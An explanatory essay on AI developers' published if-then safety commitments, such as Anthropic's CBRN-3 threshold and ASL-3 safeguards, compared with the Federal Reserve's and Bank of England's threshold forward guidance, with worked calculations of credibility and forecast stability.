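# Published conditional release commitments for frontier AI and how they shape expectations

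## What a conditional release commitment says

A conditional release commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that if a model reaches a certain ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it, or will not train it further, until certain safeguards exist. Anthropic published the first set of such commitments in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had safety frameworks, the documents that set out these commitments.

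Anthropic describes its framework as both an internal operating procedure and a way to inform the public of its plans. Whether such a framework helps outsiders predict a developer's conduct depends first on what it contains.

### From pre-training to release

The commitments concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, the model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. The result is a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its training to refuse dangerous requests, so the frameworks cover theft at length.

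Companies often start using a model internally before customers see it, and this internal use carries its own risks. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's explanation that employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure at this stage. Release comes last and can be general or restricted. In a restricted release, only selected customers get access or some of the model's abilities are blocked.

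A developer can attach a condition to any of these stages. A condition on release must be met when customers are already waiting, while one on pre-training must be met months earlier, when few people outside the company know that a training run is planned.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky gave a full early account of conditional release commitments, which he called "if-then commitments", in a primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so he was not a neutral observer. Under his definition, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to implement them.

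Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

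The scheme is attractive because people can sign the same commitment even if they disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect such models soon will also expect safeguards soon, while those who doubt they will ever arrive expect to do little beyond testing. Karnofsky also thinks the commitment helps a company plan, since a developer that expects a model with the tripwire ability in a given number of years knows when its security team has to be ready.

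Developers cannot test conclusively whether a model has reached the tripwire, because that would require having novices try to build a weapon with its help. They use stand-ins instead, most often biology or chemistry questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions probably cannot do the real task, but one that passes may not be able to either. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting when a model comes near the tripwire.

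Karnofsky acknowledges that the science was immature, and he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Careful developers might also lose ground to careless ones, so he suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that applies if a developer outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. This is a reasonable answer to the racing problem, but it makes a developer's decisions harder to predict, because an outsider also has to forecast what its rivals will do.

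### One rule, taken apart

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, contains a rule close to Karnofsky's example. Its trigger is a capability threshold called CBRN-3, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. An appendix specifies that this help is measured against what the same people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding, up to a year, and no specialist knowledge at the start. An outsider still could not apply the definition, because Anthropic treats its list of the specific abilities that worry it as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

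Detection has two steps, a preliminary check and a full test. The preliminary check establishes whether a model is notably more capable than the last one fully tested. A model meets that standard if it performs as though it had at least four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. Anthropic cites growth rates of 4.2-fold a year for computation and 2.8-fold for algorithms. At those rates, effective compute grows fourfold in a little under seven months, so either criterion leads to a full test roughly twice a year.

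In the full test, staff map how an attacker might use the model and then try to draw the dangerous ability out of it. They test versions without safety training, since someone who stole the model could remove that training. The burden of proof matters more than any single test. Anthropic must show that the model is far enough below the threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. The requirement therefore applies once Anthropic can no longer rule the ability out. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that this may happen well before anyone can demonstrate the ability.

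The safeguards that then become compulsory are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). To limit misuse, Anthropic must make it highly unlikely that attackers with realistic resources can consistently get seriously dangerous help from a generally accessible system, and it must find and fix breaches promptly. It must also protect the model weights well against criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies, though not against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic expected this to occupy 5–10% of its employees. It set no numerical pass mark for the staged attacks that test the misuse safeguards.

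If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may first use interim measures that give the same level of assurance by quicker means, such as blocking certain answers or switching users to a weaker model in one subject. If that fails, it withdraws the model and substitutes one below the threshold, or, where the problem is security, deletes the weights. Anthropic also pauses training of any model at least as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security until that security exists, but missing misuse safeguards alone do not stop training. Anthropic wrote that the harsher steps should rarely be necessary. Reaching the threshold does not by itself cancel a release, and the text suggests that the likelier result is a release with some answers blocked.

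Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, decide whether to go ahead. They judge both the capability and the safeguards, and they settle unintended ambiguities in the wording. They must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, before acting on it, but they do not need the consent of either. They also propose amendments, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version before it takes effect.

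A footnote to Anthropic's amendment procedure contains a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer relax a commitment because of what rivals do. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that puts the world at serious risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

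Other developers fill the same slots differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's biological threshold, which measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's, which measures it against a world without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, contrasts such fixed baselines with marginal ones, which count only the risk a model adds to what is already available. The Forum says a fixed baseline can put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals are less careful, while a marginal one can let risk rise gradually. A fixed baseline is easier for forecasters to work with because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a model.

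The Forum also points out that most frameworks apply two thresholds in sequence. A model first reaches a specified level of capability, and the developer then judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Outsiders may be able to predict when a model will reach the first threshold, for instance from public benchmarks, but the developer assesses the remaining risk internally.

### Dates, promises and aims

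A release date forecasts when a model will come out, without indicating what would make the developer delay it. A developer can keep a conditional commitment without ever giving a date. An unconditional promise applies whatever the models can do. One example is Anthropic's commitment, in the same policy, to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, which anybody can check at any time. Until a model comes near the threshold in the weapons rule, however, the company can keep much of that rule without giving anything up, so observers learn little about whether it would keep the rule under pressure.

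Statements of aims commit a developer to even less. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) as an "aspirational north star" and sets no consequence if the company falls short.

Real announcements mix these forms. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, in November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. The announcement gives a date with a condition, but the condition is the company's own satisfaction, so an outsider cannot independently judge whether pre-training will start in January.

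### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. These early texts differed in how much they fixed in advance. According to Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI would deploy only models that it scored "medium" risk or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those at "high" or below. Anthropic tied each level of ability to a level of protection. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but would choose among them case by case.

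At the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. They pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, and to explain how they would stay below them. They would not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only three of the sixteen had a detailed policy beforehand. Four more companies joined later.

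By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies appear on all three lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates. So half of the published policies contained the complete if-then form for both release and training. The policies have also kept changing, and Anthropic (2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite of its own policy in February 2026.

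During 2026 the conditions extended further into the stages of development before release. Anthropic's rule on pausing training predates 2026, and Google DeepMind already required a review before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. In September OpenAI argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

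Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the standards it requires before pre-training. The company also limited internal use of one model while testing continued. IANS reported that when a newly trained model advances the company's capabilities, Anthropic would test a 14-day wait before using it to help build its successor. The waiting period is the easiest of these measures for an outsider to work with because its length is specified, though only the company can see when it starts.

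### What users, investors and regulators try to predict

Users want to know whether they will get a new model, in what form, and whether the one they already depend on will stay available. A threshold rule helps some of them more than others. Under Anthropic's 2025 text, a biotechnology firm had reason to expect blocked answers or a weaker substitute in its own field, and perhaps a vetting procedure for trusted customers, while a firm that writes accounting software had little to worry about. The effect on users also depends on which stage of development is delayed. When Anthropic postponed pre-training in late 2026, its current models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

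Investors want to know when revenue will arrive and what the safeguards will cost. These became questions for the stock market on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic announced the training delay eleven days later. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Mathur reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. A shareholder who had read the conditions in advance would still not have known how long the delay would last or how many employees would be moved.

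Regulators care less about the release date than about whether the safeguards will exist when a model needs them. They can learn from a framework what the developer regards as sufficient and, where the law requires publication, can hold the company to the text. They need to foresee failures as well as releases, because a developer that reaches a threshold before finishing its security work concerns them even if it never sells access to the model.

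### How to tell whether expectations are steadier

Expectations are steadier when forecasts differ less between observers, change less when news arrives, and match more closely what the developer then does. All three can be measured using observers' estimates of the probability that a developer will put its next model on general release by a certain date. The spread is how far apart the estimates are, measured for instance by their standard deviation. The revision is the average change in the estimates after a piece of news. For the match with later conduct, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the release happens by that date, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

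None of the three measures is enough alone. Observers can agree and still be wrong, and forecasts can stay stable because nobody is paying attention. The match with developers' conduct is the most informative measure but the hardest to estimate, because each developer reaches few thresholds.

A conditional commitment should make some forecasts change sharply when observers learn more about a model, so a large revision does not necessarily mean the commitment has failed. Suppose observers give a 30% chance that the next model will pass a biological threshold. They are 90% sure of a restricted release if it does, and put the chance at 10% if it does not. Their overall forecast of a restricted release is then 34% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). When the developer announces that the model has passed, the forecast rises to 90%. It rises because observers have learned something about the model, while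 their view of how the developer would respond has not changed.

The 90% figure is the most important one because it is close to the commitment's credibility, which here means the probability outsiders assign to a developer keeping its commitment when that requires a sacrifice. If the figure falls to 60% on the day the threshold is reached, observers had learned less from the published rule than they thought.

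## Theory, and the record of central banks that announced thresholds

When a model reaches the threshold, observers can have good reason to lower their estimate of the probability that the developer will keep its promise to wait. Before then, the promise demands little of the developer and may please customers, recruits and regulators. Once the threshold is reached, the developer already has those benefits, and only the burden of waiting remains. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly in connection with monetary policy. In 2012 and 2013, two large central banks tied a future decision to a published number, much as AI developers now do. Both had dropped the number by the end of March 2014.

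### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who means well, understands the economy and picks the best available action at every point can do worse than one who follows a rule. Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and nobody would if they were sure the government would not protect them from floods. But people know that once the houses stand, the government will find it worthwhile to build dams and levees, so they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees. A plan is time-inconsistent when, as here, the planner has reason to abandon it after others have acted.

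Kydland and Prescott formalize the point with a two-period model. The policymaker's choice in the second period affects society directly, and it also affects what people do in the first period, because they try to foresee it. When the second period comes, the first can no longer be changed, so the policymaker counts only the direct effects. Finding the best plan, however, requires counting both. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if people's first-period decisions do not depend on the later policy or do not affect society's welfare.

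Their main application is inflation. In their model unemployment is u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x), where u* is the natural rate of unemployment, xᵉ is expected inflation, x is actual inflation and λ is a positive number. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the policymaker thinks inflation does more harm than good only beyond 4%. If people expect no inflation and the policymaker creates 4%, unemployment falls two percentage points below its natural rate. People can see that this is tempting, so they come to expect 4%, and xᵉ − x is then zero. Unemployment returns to its natural rate, but inflation is still 4%. A policymaker unable to create inflation would have had the same unemployment and stable prices.

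No one has to be short-sighted or dishonest for this problem to arise. Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the lack of any mechanism that would make later policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affected what people did earlier. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it occurs even in a society of identical households, not just where citizens have an obvious complaint against a greedy despot.

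A developer can therefore adopt a rule in good faith and still have second thoughts two years later. By then its staff have finished the model, and it has already benefited from any reassurance the rule gave regulators. Its customers are also in much the same position as people building on the flood plain. If they expect the developer to release the model whatever happens, they will plan products around it, and the more of them do so, the more expensive it becomes to withhold the model. A developer also has a profit motive, which the policymaker in the theory lacks, so its temptation to break the rule is presumably stronger.

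### Cheap talk, forecasts and binding promises

Publishing the promise does not by itself solve the problem. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Listeners can still learn from cheap talk if they and the speaker want the same thing. A developer that warns biotechnology firms to prepare for a vetting procedure has little reason to mislead them, because it wants approved customers ready on the first day.

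Listeners learn much less from an announcement when their interests differ from the speaker's. Suppose one developer intends to keep its rule and another does not, and both would gain from a reputation for care. If both publish the same rule, its publication does not help a reader tell which developer intends to keep it. The reader needs to see an action that the second developer would lose too much by copying. Spending on safeguards, such as the security staff Anthropic expected to need, is some evidence of this kind, though a company with valuable model weights has commercial reasons to protect them anyway.

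Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguished two kinds of forward guidance, the central bankers' name for public statements about their own future policy, above all interest rates. Guidance is "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, if the bank only forecasts the economy and its own likely response. It is "Odyssean" if the bank commits itself to something it expects to regret later, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Campbell and colleagues observe that a central bank has only its reputation for accuracy and honesty to hold it to such a commitment.

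The same sentence can be a forecast or a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, said it expected its rate to stay exceptionally low until "late 2014". It may have been forecasting a weak economy, or it may have been promising to keep the rate low even if the economy recovered sooner, so that people would spend more in the meantime. Outsiders could tell which only if the recovery came early. Anthropic's January date for pre-training was mostly a forecast, while its weapons rule has the form of a binding promise. As long as safeguards are ready before each model needs them, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer feels bound by such a rule, because it would behave the same either way.

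Campbell and colleagues also found that before the financial crisis, between February 1994 and June 2007, professional forecasters predicted less unemployment and more inflation when an FOMC statement pointed to higher interest rates. They should have predicted the reverse if the statement had revealed only that the committee was becoming stricter. They evidently thought the FOMC knew something about the strength of the economy that they did not. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) later attributed these puzzling responses entirely to Delphic guidance. But they could not explain much of the movement in interest-rate futures on announcement days, so some of the FOMC's guidance may have succeeded as Odyssean guidance too.

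News of a safety delay at an AI company is ambiguous in the same way. It may be evidence that the company keeps its rules or that its coming model is unusually capable. An investor could buy the company's shares because they expect an unusually capable model, while doubting that the company keeps its rules.

A long record may matter more than a formal promise. For 1996 to 2007, the 2012 paper compared the interest rate that markets and forecasters expected a year ahead with the rate that a simple formula would give. The difference had a standard deviation of only 9 basis points (0.09 percentage points). The FOMC also signalled 40% of its departures from the formula one quarter in advance, and another 40% earlier than that. It had never committed to the formula, yet outsiders could predict its decisions as well as if it had. They had watched it decide on interest rates about every six weeks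 for years, whereas AI developers have reached few thresholds. The favourable verdict comes partly from an insider, however, since Charles Evans, one of the paper's four economists, ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and was proposing thresholds of his own.

### What a credible rule does to forecasts

A small calculation shows which expectations a commitment should stabilize. Suppose a developer has announced a release date for its next model. The model will cross a capability threshold with probability 0.4. If it does, the required safeguards will be ready on time with probability 0.5. Let k be the commitment's credibility, meaning the probability that the developer keeps it. A developer that ignores the commitment always releases on time.

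The model stays below the threshold and comes out on time with probability 0.6. It crosses the threshold with probability 0.4, and the developer then releases on time either because it keeps the rule and the safeguards are ready (0.5k) or because it ignores the rule (1 − k). The probability of an on-time release is therefore 0.6 + 0.4(0.5k + 1 − k) = 1 − 0.2k. The developer releases a model past the threshold without safeguards only if the safeguards are late and it ignores the rule, so the probability of that is 0.2(1 − k).

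| Chance that the developer keeps its rule (k) | Release on time, with or without safeguards | Release past the threshold without safeguards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Moving k from 0 to 1 removes a 20% risk of an unsafeguarded release and creates a 20% risk of delay. A regulator can then rule out the event it fears most, but a customer waiting for the model can no longer count on the release date. For an observer with the right probabilities, the expected Brier score worsens from 0 to 0.16 on whether the model arrives on time and improves from 0.16 to 0 on whether it comes out unsafeguarded. A credible rule therefore makes conduct more predictable but dates less certain, so measuring only release dates would make the commitment look like a failure.

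Real developers probably belong in the middle row, where k is 0.5. Once a model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are late, an observer who knows that k is 0 can predict the release with certainty, and one who knows that k is 1 can predict the delay. At 0.5 the observer can do no better than chance, so a rule that developers keep half the time makes their behavior harder to predict in this situation than no rule at all.

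Observers also disagree about k, and a survey taken before the commitment is tested can easily miss how much. If one observer believes k is 0.9 and another believes it is 0.3, their forecasts of an on-time release are 82% and 94%, which look close. Once they learn that the model has crossed the threshold and the safeguards are late, their forecasts of a delay are 90% and 30%.

The calculation holds the chance of ready safeguards fixed at 0.5, which probably biases it against the rule. A developer that knows it will have to wait has a reason to start its security work early, as Karnofsky argued in his primer. If a fully credible rule raised the chance of readiness to 0.8, the risk of delay would fall from 20% to 8%. As in Kydland and Prescott's theory, a promise about the future changes behaviour today, but here the behaviour is that of the developer making the promise.

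### What observers learn when a developer complies

Credibility changes as observers watch what the developer does. Suppose they think there is a 0.6 probability that the developer is committed, meaning it always complies with its rule. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which complies with probability 0.7 when compliance requires little sacrifice and 0.2 when it requires a large one.

If the developer complies when doing so is easy, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is committed from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.68. If it complies when doing so is hard, the probability rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 0.88. Observers need to see five easy acts of compliance to become more confident than they would be after a single hard one. One breach reduces the probability to zero, because a committed developer never breaks the rule.

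These results change k, the chance that the developer complies when doing so requires a significant sacrifice. Before observers have seen anything, k is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. After they see the developer comply once at a significant sacrifice, k rises to about 0.91. In the earlier example, this lowers the risk of an unsafeguarded release from 6.4% to just under 2% and makes the date a little less certain. Seeing the developer comply when it gives up little raises k only to about 0.75.

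Observers often cannot tell whether a developer lost a little or a lot by delaying a release, since the developer knows this best. If they think the two cases equally likely, they should put an opportunist's chance of complying at 0.45, and one act of compliance then raises their trust in the developer from 0.6 to about 0.77. An opportunist that understands this has a strong incentive to present a small loss as a large one. It can also comply whenever the loss is small to build trust for the case that matters, and if it always does so, observers learn nothing from compliance in those cases. In AI, the evidence to look for is a developer that waited when it clearly had a lot to lose by waiting.

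### The Federal Reserve's 6.5%

In 2011 Evans proposed that the FOMC pledge to start raising its interest rate from zero once unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. The Federal Reserve (2012) adopted a looser version on 12 December 2012. The FOMC wrote that it "currently anticipates" keeping its rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment remained above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, and longer-term inflation expectations stayed well anchored. It added that it would also consider other information.

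The FOMC worded the threshold as a forecast, although the number made it look like a promise. According to The Washington Times (2012), Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, told reporters that the Fed would consider raising rates once unemployment reached 6.5%. Outsiders knew roughly what the FOMC would do while unemployment was above 6.5%, but very little about what it would do below that level.

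This gap became important as unemployment fell. In December 2013 the FOMC said it would probably hold the rate steady until "well past the time" when unemployment dropped below 6.5%. On 19 March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the Federal Reserve (2014) removed the 6.5% threshold and said it would use a wide range of information to decide how long to hold the rate. It also said that its intentions had not changed.

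Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, explained the decision that afternoon (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference*, 2014). She said the labour market had improved faster than the FOMC anticipated, and inflation had been lower. The guidance had been easy to give while unemployment was far above 6.5%, because the committee "wouldn't dream" of raising rates at that point unless inflation became a significant concern. As unemployment neared 6.5%, people wanted to know how the committee would decide once it fell below that level. Yellen thought the threshold had been effective and that the new text gave the public more information, even though it had no number.

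Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, voted against the new guidance. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he agreed that the numerical guidance had been highly effective at shaping market expectations, and concluded that the FOMC should have chosen another number. He suggested 5.5% unemployment, with a lower ceiling for expected inflation and an explicit escape clause for risks to financial stability. He argued that without such figures the public could not tell how quickly the committee wanted to reach full employment, and that this uncertainty would hold back the economy.

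Kocherlakota has the stronger argument on predictability, because an observer can predict little from a list of everything the committee will consider. But his remedy would only have postponed the problem until unemployment reached 5.5%, when the public would again have asked what came next.

It is hard to tell from market prices how much dropping the threshold mattered, because the Fed released new forecasts at the same time. Matthews (2014), in *The Fed doesn't care about the unemployment rate anymore*, wrote that the change seemed to surprise investors. Shares and government bonds fell that day, but the financial news site ThinkAdvisor (2014) linked the fall to the forecasts, in which more Fed officials now expected a rate of at least 1% by the end of 2015 and 2.25% a year later. Event studies of AI companies face the same problem when a safety announcement coincides with other news.

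### The Bank of England's 7%

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) set out a more carefully designed rule. Its Monetary Policy Committee intended to keep its interest rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment, which had been around 8% since 2009, fell to 7%. The committee called this a threshold and not a trigger, meaning that it would reconsider the rate when unemployment reached 7% but might well leave the rate unchanged.

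Three "knockouts" could cancel the guidance earlier. The first applied if the committee thought inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher, and the Bank specified that members would average the probabilities for the quarters in that period. The second applied if people's medium-term inflation expectations were no longer anchored to the 2% target. The third applied if the Financial Policy Committee publicly judged that low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators could not contain by other means. Like the competitor clauses in AI frameworks, the knockouts are escape clauses, but the Bank published more of the test in advance and gave one of the decisions to a separate committee.

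The Bank also explained that it chose unemployment because the figure relates directly to spare capacity in the economy, fluctuates less than some alternatives, seldom needs large revisions, and is widely understood. The OBR (2013), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, noted at the time that one aim of announcing a threshold was to reduce uncertainty about future policy.

People quickly translated the 7% unemployment threshold into a date. The education site tutor2u told its readers to expect exceptionally low rates well into 2015 and possibly 2016. Unemployment then fell faster than the Bank had forecast, and the Bank replaced the threshold with open-ended guidance after only six months. *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) dates the new guidance to 12 February 2014.

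The Bank's unemployment forecast had been wrong, but the Bank had kept to its rule. Tying a decision to unemployment allows its date to move when the economy surprises everyone, as happened here. The guidance correctly described how the committee would behave while unemployment was above 7%, but the threshold was a poor guide to the next rate increase, as the Bank had warned it might be. According to Ehrmann and colleagues, British and American policy rates were both still at or below 1% at the end of 2016.

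An AI developer could have the same experience. If a model reaches a threshold a year earlier than expected, outsiders will revise their forecasts of its release date, and some will complain that the framework misled them. It would be fairer to criticize the developer for not saying clearly enough what it would do next.

### Bond yields and disagreement between forecasters

Ehrmann and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether such guidance steadies expectations. They collected the guidance of six central banks and sorted it into three types. Threshold guidance depends on economic outcomes, calendar guidance names a date, and open-ended guidance uses phrases such as "an extended period". To compare similar conditions, they used only periods when policy rates were at or below 1%.

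For their first measure, they used 4,919 releases of economic data from 2000 to 2016, including inflation, growth and unemployment figures. They calculated how far each figure differed from what the market had expected, and scaled these surprises to make them comparable. They then recorded how much the yield on two-year government bonds changed from an hour before each release to an hour after. If investors feel sure about future interest rates, a surprising figure should move these yields less. This measure is close to the revision measure of steadier expectations.

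The second measure, calculated for 669 monthly observations, is the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of professional forecasts of short-term interest rates three months ahead. Without guidance, the gap averaged 0.226 percentage points.

| Guidance in force | Change in two-year yield for a typical surprise, in basis points | Disagreement between forecasters, compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|
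| None | 0.44 | – |
| Threshold | 0.10 | 31% lower |
| Open-ended | 0.49 | 13% lower, not statistically significant |
| Calendar, up to 18 months ahead | 0.94 | 40% lower, not statistically significant |
| Calendar, more than 18 months ahead | 0.13 | 51% lower |

Threshold guidance cut the response to news by about three quarters and disagreement by about a third. Guidance that gave a distant date reduced the response to news by about as much and disagreement by more. Vague guidance had no measurable effect, and guidance that gave a near date more than doubled the response to news. The comparison between threshold and vague guidance is encouraging for AI developers, since a framework with stated thresholds resembles threshold guidance, while a general statement of good intentions resembles vague guidance.

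The evidence for the finding about thresholds is limited, because only three central banks used them and only 9% of the data releases fell in those periods. Forecasters also disagreed less about economic growth at those times, so a calmer outlook could explain part of their agreement about interest rates. The size of the effect depends on which forecasts are used. *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, found that threshold guidance roughly halved disagreement in forecasts a year ahead.

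The result for near dates is weaker still. Most of the observations for distant dates came from the United States, so comparing near and distant dates partly means comparing countries. In a longer sample, guidance with near dates no longer amplified the response to news when the central bank was also buying bonds. Jeffrey Campbell, who helped develop the distinction between Delphic and Odyssean guidance, urged caution about this result in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"* (2019).

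Ehrmann and colleagues explain how weak guidance can leave investors more uncertain than before. In their model, investors learn about future interest rates from their own research, public news and market prices, which combine everyone's research. Guidance gives them direct information, so they rely less on their own research. Prices then reflect less of that research, and everyone learns less from them. Strong guidance more than makes up for this loss, but weak guidance may not.

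In the model, however, stronger guidance always reduces disagreement among forecasters, even when it raises uncertainty. If analysts stopped investigating an AI developer's safeguards because it had published a framework, their forecasts might converge for the same reason. Neither of the study's two measures would show that forecasters knew less, because neither compares their forecasts with what the central bank later did.

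Ehrmann and colleagues also had too few cases to establish whether people discount a bank's new dates after it has moved the old ones. They note that a threshold based on a single number is easy to understand but may prove too simple, so that the bank has to depart from it. A long list of indicators is more accurate, but its implications are unclear when the indicators disagree. They cite a survey in which academics strongly preferred threshold guidance, while the heads of central banks preferred open-ended guidance.

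### Unemployment figures and capability tests

Official statisticians measure unemployment with published methods on a fixed schedule, and the central bank cannot switch to a different survey to get a result it prefers. AI developers usually test their own models for dangerous abilities. They choose the tests, decide how hard to try to bring out an ability, and judge whether the result counts. An outsider predicting when a model will cross a threshold therefore has to forecast both the model's ability and the developer's judgment of it. In the worked example, this makes the 0.4 uncertain as well as k. An opportunist can also conclude that the model has not reached the threshold, which is less noticeable than breaking the rule.

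The thresholds also work in opposite directions. The Fed and the Bank of England promised to keep interest rates low, and those promises lapsed once unemployment fell to a set level. An AI developer's promise restrains it very little until a model reaches the threshold, which is when the promise becomes hard to keep. Low inflation made it easy for the Fed, at least, to keep rates down while its threshold was in force. In the second worked example, keeping a promise when it was easy moved observers only from 0.6 to 0.68. The central banks' record shows that published thresholds can steady markets before they are reached, but it is much less informative about whether an organisation keeps its word when that becomes painful.

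Outsiders can see immediately whether a central bank has changed its interest rate, but not whether a developer has paused a training run or restricted internal use of a model. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013) presents the Bank's inflation target as an instruction from the government. Developers, by contrast, wrote the first frameworks for themselves and can amend them.

Rivals may make the largest difference. The Bank of England has no rival in setting Britain's official interest rate, so it loses no customers by waiting, but a developer that delays a model may lose customers within weeks. Suppose observers think there is a 30% chance that a rival will have just released a comparable model. They expect the developer to keep its rule with probability 0.4 in that case, and 0.9 if its rivals are behind. Its overall credibility is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75, and the risk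 of an unsafeguarded release rises from 2% to 5%.

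## Studies of the published texts and of compliance

Outsiders can try to judge whether a developer will keep a burdensome promise by reading it closely, looking at how the developer treated earlier promises, or relying on someone with access to the company. Most research so far uses public documents. The main exception is METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, done from inside the company over eleven weeks.

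### Counting clauses and scoring them

For the December 2025 edition of its survey, METR checked twelve published policies for nine elements and quoted the passages it found. All twelve included safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way of updating the text, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. This matters to forecasters because a company that doesn't draw out those abilities may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold.

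*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used a finer scale than a checklist, which marks weak and strong clauses the same. Each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion received a score, with supporting quotations and a reason. The researchers worked for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management.

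Their ideal framework begins with the maximum risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. It then defines, in measurable terms, the level of risk that triggers the if-then rule and how well the safeguards must work from then on.

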